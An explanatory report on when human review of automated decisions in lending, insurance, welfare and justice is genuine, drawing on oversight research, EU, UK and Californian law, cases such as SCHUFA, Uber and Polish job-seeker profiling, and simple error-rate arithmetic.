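# Human override of automated decisions in health, finance and justice: what genuine intervention requires

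## What an override is and where the human stands

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an insurer pays for a treatment or a judge releases a defendant before trial. Some of this software learns its rules from past data, and some applies rules that officials or programmers wrote. Very often a person involved in the process has the power, at least on paper, to overrule the software. An override is that person's decision to replace, reverse or stop an automated output so that the outcome changes.

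Lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere rely on such people as a safeguard. Whether they work as one depends on much more than their presence, as following a single decision from start to finish shows.

### One refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software gathers data on her income, debts and repayment history. A model turns the data into a score, say an 8 per cent chance that she will fail to repay. The bank has set its cut-off at 6 per cent, so the software recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer looks at the recommendation and either confirms or changes it. The bank then carries out the decision by sending her a letter and closing the file. If she thinks the bank got it wrong, she can appeal, and another employee may reopen the case. An insurance claim goes through much the same steps, except that the data are medical notes and policy terms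 and the result is a denial of payment.

Each step can go wrong in its own way. The income figure may be out of date, or the model may score self-employed people inaccurately. Managers set the cut-off according to how many bad loans the bank can bear, so it is not a prediction. A loan officer who sees only the number 8 and the word "refuse" cannot tell how each step contributed to the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation usually rests on a series of earlier automated steps, even where a person formally decides.

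The officer's override also helps only one applicant. It does not change the cut-off for the next person with a score of 7, or improve the weak model used for the next self-employed applicant.

### Four places to stand

The loan officer occupies only one of the positions that a bank or insurer could give to a human reviewer.

| Position | Cases the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
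| Approving each case | All of them, before they take effect | Any single outcome, before the applicant feels it |
| Reviewing flagged cases | Those that a filter picks out, such as scores near the cut-off | The flagged outcomes only |
| Monitoring a running system | Totals and trends, few individual files | The system: stop it, slow it down, move the cut-off |
| Reviewing after a complaint | Cases of people who object | A past outcome, once the refusal has done some of its damage |

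In the arrangement in the top row, which specialists call a human in the loop, a person must act before the output takes effect. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage the most consequential, because the reviewer can still prevent harm. It is also expensive, and an organisation that bought the software for speed will be tempted to give each case very little time.

Filtering saves that time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hiring tool that sets aside applicants whose automated evaluation was obviously fair, so the reviewer has far fewer files to read. But the reviewer then depends on the filter, and nobody checks a wrong refusal that it misses. The EDPS adds that many people assume a system will refer unusual cases to a person, though it may have no mechanism for doing so. In its example, a benefits system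 should alert an official when someone's income records conflict with their declared income, but a designer has to build in that alert.

A monitor has wider power but less detail about individual cases. She might notice that refusals in one region have doubled since Monday and halt the system without learning which applicants deserved a loan. Reviewers who handle complaints see plenty of detail, but only about a small, self-selected group. Some organisations also check a random sample of finished decisions. The EDPS points out that this too happens after the fact and does nothing for a person whose case falls outside the sample.

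### Token review and two opposite mistakes

In practice, any of these positions can amount to token review, which is human sign-off that has no real chance of changing the outcome. The term echoes European guidance on data protection law quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under that guidance, oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation cannot escape the rules on solely automated decisions (those taken without meaningful human involvement) by "fabricating human involvement". Similarly, in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), human intervention requires a person with both the competence and the authority to change the output.

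Token review can arise without anyone planning it, through automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its failure to raise an alert, instead of checking the evidence. A loan officer who has full authority but confirms every refusal because the computer is usually right has no effect on outcomes. The EDPS concludes that a process is in effect automated where people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, and that organisations should presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences reinforces the habit.

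Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong output, as when a bank officer refuses a sound applicant because the software recommended it. An error of omission is missing something the software failed to flag, as when a forged payslip passes the bank's fraud check and the officer therefore never opens it. A reviewer can catch the wrong refusal by questioning the recommendation, but she has to search unprompted to find the forgery, and she cannot do that if she receives only flagged cases.

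People also err in the other direction, through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even where it is more accurate than their own judgment. Sterz and colleagues describe reviewers who override accurate or fair outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. They also mention staff in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs on purpose in order to feel needed. Frequent overrides are therefore no more proof of good oversight than rare ones. The woman with the 8 per cent score may really be unable to repay, in which case approving her loan would not help her.

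### Four conditions for effective oversight

The most useful general account of what a reviewer needs comes from Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. They reason that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so they call a person effective only if he or she is in a position to reduce it, which requires four things.

*Causal power* means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. What this requires varies. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking. Watching alone is never enough, and neither are "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or reviewer input that the workplace ignores by default. These differ from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line.

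*Epistemic access* means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can be imperfect as long as it is enough for the job.

*Self-control* means the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. If overseeing a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight fails even if the controls work and the screen shows everything.

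*Fitting intentions* means the person wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer may lack motivation or have a conflicting interest. At worst, a racist who oversees admissions software could use the override to mark down applicants of colour.

These conditions are a definition reached by argument. Words like "sufficient" are deliberately vague because a trading floor and a benefits office need different things. An organisation can use the conditions to decide what to look for, but not how much is enough.

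The definition also affects who can be blamed, because the authors argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacks any one of them is therefore not responsible in this sense for what the machine did, even if they signed off on the decision. People in that position seem to sense this. In the drone experiment that *Don't blame me* (2026) reports, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash than those who had one. Green (2022) argues that human oversight policies can also let vendors and public agencies shirk accountability for the harm that algorithms do.

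The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with *agency*, which means the operator must be able to override when appropriate. It counts fear of the consequences as a loss of agency. This shifts the focus from the reviewer's state of mind to their standing with their manager. The change is sensible for offices, where fear of a manager is probably a more common obstacle than a seizure or lack of sleep, but it risks overlooking simple inattention. The EDPS also makes the organisation and its suppliers, as well as the individual operator, responsible for meeting the conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly gives some responsibility to the people who design interfaces and jobs. They cannot keep out a reviewer with bad intentions, but they may make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

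### From conditions to practical questions

For someone inspecting a real bank, hospital or court, the conditions come down to six questions.

A reviewer needs the *authority* to change the result. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

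A reviewer may be able to detect an error without having the information or skill to judge it. A loan officer, for example, may sense that a refusal is odd but be unable to say why, because the screen shows a score without the income figure behind it.

A reviewer needs enough time to intervene. Sterz and colleagues observe that a reviewer with only a few seconds per warning may not know enough to act on it, and that in extreme cases nobody can reach the button in time.

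Incentives can discourage people from intervening. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices and cared less about whether they were right. The EDPS also cites an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received advice either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

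The last question is *timing*, meaning whether the case reaches the person while the outcome can still be changed. Even a reviewer with every other advantage can only apologise and pay compensation if the file arrives a month after a family has lost its home.

### The Polish job-seekers

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices sorted unemployed people using a simple scoring tool, a questionnaire with points attached. The case is unusually well documented.

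*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes software that scored unemployed people on 24 questions and placed them in one of three profiles. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age, education and time out of work, and a counsellor chose the rest from set lists during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most programmes. The counsellor could change the profile before it took effect, so the human in the loop had formal authority over every case.

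Counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles, though 49.3 per cent of counsellors had used the override at least once. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, it was a real option, but the employment service had made it unattractive. Counsellors had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that the system registered all such changes. The option was hardly real in some offices, where, the EDPS reports, local managers discouraged overrides or banned them outright because they feared scrutiny from above.

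Counsellors had little time as well as little encouragement. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate as about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors also had little guidance. The ministry told them in its training material that they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not match his answers. This presented the override as a defence against dishonest job-seekers, although the people who most needed it were those whom the tool had misjudged.

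The override rate of 0.58 per cent is worrying because the people who used the tool did not think it was nearly always right. In *Poland*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Jedrzej Niklas cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. He attributes the rarity of overrides to lack of time and to fear of repercussions if a supervisor later questioned the decision. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it. Automation bias is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, because these counsellors doubted the machine and still let its answer stand. *How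 Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) looks beyond the limits of human attention to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology.

The counsellors still had influence, however, much of it earlier in the process, when they entered the data. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless client she would tick "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills", depending on what she thought the real obstacle was. Another strategy was to make sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Choosing answers this way required no written justification and did not count as an override. Job-seekers could not see which answers the counsellor had chosen and had no procedure for appealing against the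 profile.

The system ended for a different reason, a 2018 ruling by Poland's constitutional court that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

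## When the law treats human involvement as real

The ruling that ended the Polish scheme concerned who may choose the data, not whether counsellors genuinely reviewed the profiles. Other European cases have depended on whether human review was genuine, because EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. An organisation avoids the restriction if it can show that a person was genuinely involved.

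### Article 22, step by step

The restriction is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, links it to human dignity, on the principle that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, said in a case about credit scores that the article applies only if three conditions are all met (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023).

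There must be a *decision*. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court reads it broadly enough to include calculating a score.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest *solely on automated processing*. If the loan officer in the earlier example genuinely considers the application, the refusal is partly hers and the article does not apply, but it may apply if she only clicks "confirm".

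The decision must also have *legal effects* or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's contract is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement as examples of decisions that Article 22 covers.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU treats the "right" not to be subject to such decisions as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The rules are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. An insurer that uses software to refuse claims based on medical notes would need suitable safeguards and either explicit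 consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Even when a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights.

Human reviewers can have two roles under Article 22. A loan officer who takes part before the refusal can keep the decision outside the article. An employee who reopens the file after a complaint provides a safeguard, but the original refusal remains automated.

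The rule also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. If a bank lets its software decide, it must find an exception, provide the safeguards and give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved, duties it avoids if it has a genuine reviewer. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Ljubiša Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, explains that a Dutch appeal court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions, whereas Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not solely automated. On the Dutch reading, an applicant may be entitled to less information because a loan officer looked at her file. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person formally decides.

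The law leaves the meaning of genuine involvement to guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. These guidelines are the source of the warning against a "token gesture". In Metikoš's summary, the intervention must not be merely symbolic, and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank can document authority and competence with a job description and a training record. It is harder to show that the review is more than symbolic, because that depends on what the loan officer does with the file.

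### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the German case that produced the CJEU's judgment, the human reviewer and the software belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

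OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court answered yes in December 2023. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic forum on constitutional law, points out that it was also clear that granting or refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The difficulty was whether the score, which only informs the lender's choice, could count as a decision. The CJEU relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden court that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Since the score played a determining role, producing it was already a decision that significantly affected the applicant. (In *Loomis*,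 a sentencing case in Wisconsin, the judges likewise allowed a risk score as long as it was not determinative.)

The court was also worried that a credit agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to a lender. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring logic to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally do not have that information.

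SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. Germany has a law on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it provides such an exception, since it regulates the use of a score and not its creation.

For human override, the important part of the judgment is the kind of evidence the court accepted. The court considered how often a poor score led to a refusal. It did not ask whether bank staff had the power to lend to someone with a poor score, though they presumably did. The test therefore depends on how staff behave as well as what authority they have.

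The test is still rough. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear how the test applies if lenders refuse 70 per cent of low-scoring applicants. The refusal rate shows how much the outcome depends on the score, which is what the court needed to know, but not whether the review was any good. A bank that refuses 97 out of 100 such applicants may employ a loan officer who barely opens the files, or a careful one who reads them all and finds that the score was wrong in three cases.

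Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention by the organisation responsible for the processing. If the credit score itself counts as the decision, that organisation seems to be the credit agency. Its staff can correct a wrong debt record but cannot lower the bank's cut-off or grant the loan, so an applicant may need human intervention at both the agency and the bank.

### Two reviewers at Uber

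Courts have examined a review process most fully in cases brought by drivers who lost their accounts with Uber, the ride-hailing company. These are employment cases, but the same legal test would apply to a bank or an insurer.

*Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) describes a case involving drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The company accused them of collecting cancellation fees by posing as both passenger and driver, or of manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides. Uber said that software had only flagged suspected fraud and that a specialised team had then investigated under internal protocols. It said two team members had to agree before an account was closed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention and ruled against the drivers.

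On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about the same process for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, describes a process in which software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two employees from Uber's operational risk team then had to confirm or rule it out. The protocols required the employees to analyse facts beyond the software's information before they decided. But Uber did not explain to the court how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

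The court also noted that Uber had not made clear "what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The reviewers had worked remotely, from an office in Kraków. The judges concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to a note by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

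The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court found that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

According to TaxiPoint, an Uber spokesperson said that the company had robust procedures, including meaningful human review, as the lower court had accepted, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances between 2018 and 2020. The second point is partly fair. The judges ruled on what Uber had proved about particular cases, and a company with the same procedure and better records might have won.

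The ruling is useful because the appeal court required evidence that the reviewers had affected the result, whereas the lower court had been satisfied with two reviewers, a unanimity rule and a written protocol. A bank in the same position would need to show who looked at a file, what they knew and what they considered apart from the score. Whether the reviewer interviewed the person affected is a less convincing test. An interview can bring out facts that the software never had, such as an innocent reason for a cancelled trip. But a reviewer can also listen and confirm the deactivation anyway, and an organisation that knows an interview will satisfy a court may schedule one for that purpose.

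The court also took a broad view of significant effects. In a separate 2021 ruling, the district court had held that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly. The appeal judges ordered Uber to disclose how it allocated work. They also considered its pricing system as a whole, because it applied to every ride and each decision affected what a driver earned. By the same reasoning, many small automated decisions about one patient or borrower might together have a significant effect.

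The drivers had won, but in October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly explained the decisions to two of them. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case.

### The fine of August 2026

A larger case against Uber began in 2020 with a complaint to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and fined the company €824.99 million in August 2026. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

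The fine covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension, and to permanent deactivation if they persisted. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

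Uber rejects both the findings and the size of the fine, which the authority calculated as a fraction of the company's turnover in 2025. According to Sterling, Uber said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivation over low ratings, which contradicts the regulator, and said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for that reason in 2021.

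On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by that date. The board adds that Uber has stopped the violations.

Although the fine is very large, the case reveals less about the quality of human review than the 2023 judgment, because the appeal court examined actual reviewers and found their role symbolic, while the regulator found that there was no reviewer. The regulator's decision is more useful on timing. Uber's defence relies partly on checks that came after a suspension, when the driver had already stopped earning. In a statement that Sterling quotes, Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the drivers had no income "from one moment to the next". A hospital or insurer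 that automatically suspends someone's treatment and promises a review later would face the same objection.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The GDPR cases all concern whether a person took part in a decision that had already been made. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a system is being designed. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, pricing health and life insurance, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and several tasks in policing and the courts.

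The developer must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

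Most of this list corresponds to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues describe. The item on automation bias comes closest to their condition of self-control. The list does not cover reviewers who have bad intentions, or who know what is wrong but are afraid to say so.

Some of that responsibility falls to the deployer, meaning the bank, hospital or agency that uses the system. Under Article 26, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. "Support" could be read to include enough time for each case, but the act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload.

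Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to pick a suspect out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm someone is who they say they are, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also waive the rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

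How much a second person helps depends on whether the two people judge separately. Suppose each of two officers would confirm 40 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If the second officer sees that the first has already agreed, or if the same high confidence score sways them both, the figure could stay close to 40 per cent. Independent checks also block more correct matches. If each officer rejects 10 per cent of them, 19 per cent will be blocked, because one rejection is enough. Uber's two reviewers also had to agree, but that did not persuade the Amsterdam judges that either had made a difference.

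These duties do not yet bind the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main test for a European borrower or patient. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the original text is still in force in the EU.

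### Can a law require awareness?

The reference to automation bias is the most novel part of Article 14, and probably the hardest to enforce. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that lawmakers took a concept from psychology and made the developer responsible for enabling people to be aware of it. But much of the bias comes from the context in which people work, which the developer does not control. For example, a software company that puts a warning on the screen cannot stop a bank from giving each loan officer 200 files a day.

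They also question whether awareness is the right target. An inspector can check that the bank's manual has a page on automation bias and that staff have attended a course. It is much less clear how to prove whether a particular officer was aware of the bias when she confirmed a particular refusal. Even perfect awareness might change little, since the Polish counsellors already doubted their tool and seldom overrode it.

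Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the act should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They also propose that the technical standards detailing the act's duties refer to current research on how people work with AI. That seems sensible, since a standard is easier to update than a statute. It would also let regulators require observable evidence, such as a developer's test of whether users catch deliberately planted errors. But results from one workplace may not carry over to another, so a system could pass in the developer's laboratory and fail in an overworked benefits office.

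### The British and Californian definitions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the regulators' earlier view into statute. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. This points towards the question in *SCHUFA* of how much the decision depended on the score.

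The UK has also loosened the rule itself, so organisations may now take significant decisions by software alone in many more situations, provided they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records. For ordinary credit decisions, the law now relies less on human approval beforehand and more on human review of complaints. Ministers can also specify by regulation which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

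The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, goes further than the statute in its guidance on AI. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. High agreement alone is not a failing, because the system may be right, but it obliges the organisation to produce some evidence that reviewers considered the outputs.

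California's definition is the most concrete. The state's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions, with duties that apply from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business avoids the rules if a person is involved in the decision, and involvement has a specific meaning. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. (Laws in some US states that require a physician to review insurance denials are a separate matter.)

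A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it on them, explain it on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. It can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. As in Europe, human review can either exempt a decision from the rules or serve as a safeguard within them. The rules cover less of finance and health than the list of areas suggests, because California's privacy law excludes much of the data that banks and hospitals already handle under other statutes.

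### Formal powers or performance

These rules differ most in the evidence that would satisfy them. An organisation can meet a requirement for competence, training and authority before its reviewer examines any cases, and most of the deployer's duties under the AI Act are of this kind. California's rules also cover what the reviewer does with the case. The Amsterdam appeal judges likewise wanted proof that Uber's staff had made a difference. Under *SCHUFA* and the British guidance, the relevant evidence is the pattern across many cases.

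If each test had applied to the Polish employment offices, the results could have differed widely. The counsellors would probably have passed a check on their powers, because they had formal authority and training. They had also met every job-seeker in person, which was the fact that persuaded the Amsterdam court in the case of Uber's fourth driver. It is less clear that they would have met California's definition, because a five-minute interview may leave little time for analysis. Under the approach in *SCHUFA*, the scheme would look close to automatic, because the counsellors left 99.42 per cent of the software's profiles unchanged.

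The last answer seems closest to the truth about that system, but a job-seeker would also want to know how many of those unchanged profiles were wrong, and whether counsellors improved the 0.58 per cent they changed. No rule described here requires anyone to measure either.

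## How to tell whether overrides improve decisions

Three numbers determine whether a reviewer makes decisions better or worse. The machine error rate, e, is the share of automated outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, h, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. An overall override rate, such as the 0.58 per cent in Poland, combines all three.

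The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and point out that overseers can also introduce errors. Both standards require comparing actual outcomes with what would have happened if every automated output had stood. For a yes-or-no decision, this comparison takes only simple arithmetic.

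### The break-even point

Suppose a bank's software approves or refuses loans, and a reviewer, Ruth, checks every output. She leaves some of the software's errors in place, a share e(1 − h) of all cases. She also turns some right outputs into wrong ones, a share (1 − e)f. The final error rate is the sum:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Ruth improves on the software if this sum is smaller than e. That happens when the errors she removes, e × h, outnumber the errors she adds, (1 − e) × f, or in other words when

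h / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. If the software errs in one case out of ten, there are nine right outputs for each wrong one, so Ruth must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. (The formula needs a small change if there are three or more options, as in Poland, because a reviewer can then replace one wrong answer with another.)

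Say Ruth overrides 50 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of ten.

| In 1,000 cases | Software wrong in 10% | Software wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors Ruth corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Right outputs Ruth overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 95 | 59 |

The reviewer slightly reduces errors when she checks the weaker software, but almost triples them when she checks the better software. She breaks even when the software's error rate is about 9 per cent, and below that rate her overrides add more errors than they correct. A bank that buys better software and keeps the same careful reviewer could therefore make more mistakes than if it let the software decide alone.

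In other words, more than half of Ruth's overrides must be right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this for doctors who use a diagnostic AI that is more accurate than they are. As long as the doctor never rejects a diagnosis that both they and the AI reached, the pair outperforms either alone only if the AI was wrong in most of the cases where the doctor overruled it.

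They checked this against seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer (often a simulated one) and then decided. In four of the seven, covering knee scans, heart traces and two kinds of endoscopy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the condition failed. Clinicians in those studies who kept their own view against the AI's were right no more than half the time. In the other three, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. The largest gain, 9 per cent, came from a study with only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays, so it may not hold elsewhere.

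*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a larger loss of accuracy in an experiment on detecting lies. The better of its two models was right about 90 per cent of the time, but people who saw that model's predictions before judging for themselves were right only 76 per cent of the time.

So far, every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that Ruth works for a health insurer and sees only the treatments that its software has refused. If she leaves a wrong refusal in place, a patient goes without care. If she overturns a right one, the insurer pays for something the policy does not cover. Call these costs C(missed) and C(false). Review is then worthwhile if

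h / f > (1 − e) / e × C(false) / C(missed)

With a machine error rate of 2 per cent, Ruth's ratio of ten is enough for her overrides to improve decisions if wrongly refusing a treatment is more than 4.9 times as bad as wrongly paying for one. It probably is for cancer surgery, but may not be for a second pair of glasses. The insurer and the patient are likely to disagree about how much worse a wrong refusal is, and they cannot settle that with statistics.

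If a reviewer checks approvals as well as refusals, each type of decision needs its own calculation. Overturning a correct approval harms a patient in the same way as leaving a wrong refusal in place, so the two harms swap places in the formula. Errors of the same type also differ in severity, and counting them may understate the good Ruth does if the ten she catches are the ten worst. The formula also leaves out her salary and the delay she causes.

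### Why the override rate misleads

Organisations that monitor their reviewers often count overrides, because the computer already stores them. Ruth's colleagues Omar and Jan each override 95 of 1,000 outputs from the software that errs in 10 per cent of cases. Omar overrides only wrong outputs, while Jan picks cases at random without reading the files.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors after review |
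|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (h = 50%, f = 5%) | 95 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Omar (h = 95%, f = 0) | 95 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Jan (h = f = 9.5%) | 95 | about 10 | about 85 | about 176 |

The reviewers look identical on a dashboard that shows only overrides. A reviewer who overturned only correct outputs would look the same too, and would leave 195 errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the rate at which people follow an AI determines only a range for their final accuracy, and that this range narrows as they follow it more often.

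The override rate limits how many decisions a reviewer can improve. Polish counsellors changed 5.8 profiles in every 1,000, so they corrected at most that many errors. If the tool misjudged even 5 per cent of job-seekers, or 50 in every 1,000, at least 44 of those errors remained. A very low override rate therefore means that review made little difference, for better or worse, but we need the tool's error rate to know whether there was much to correct.

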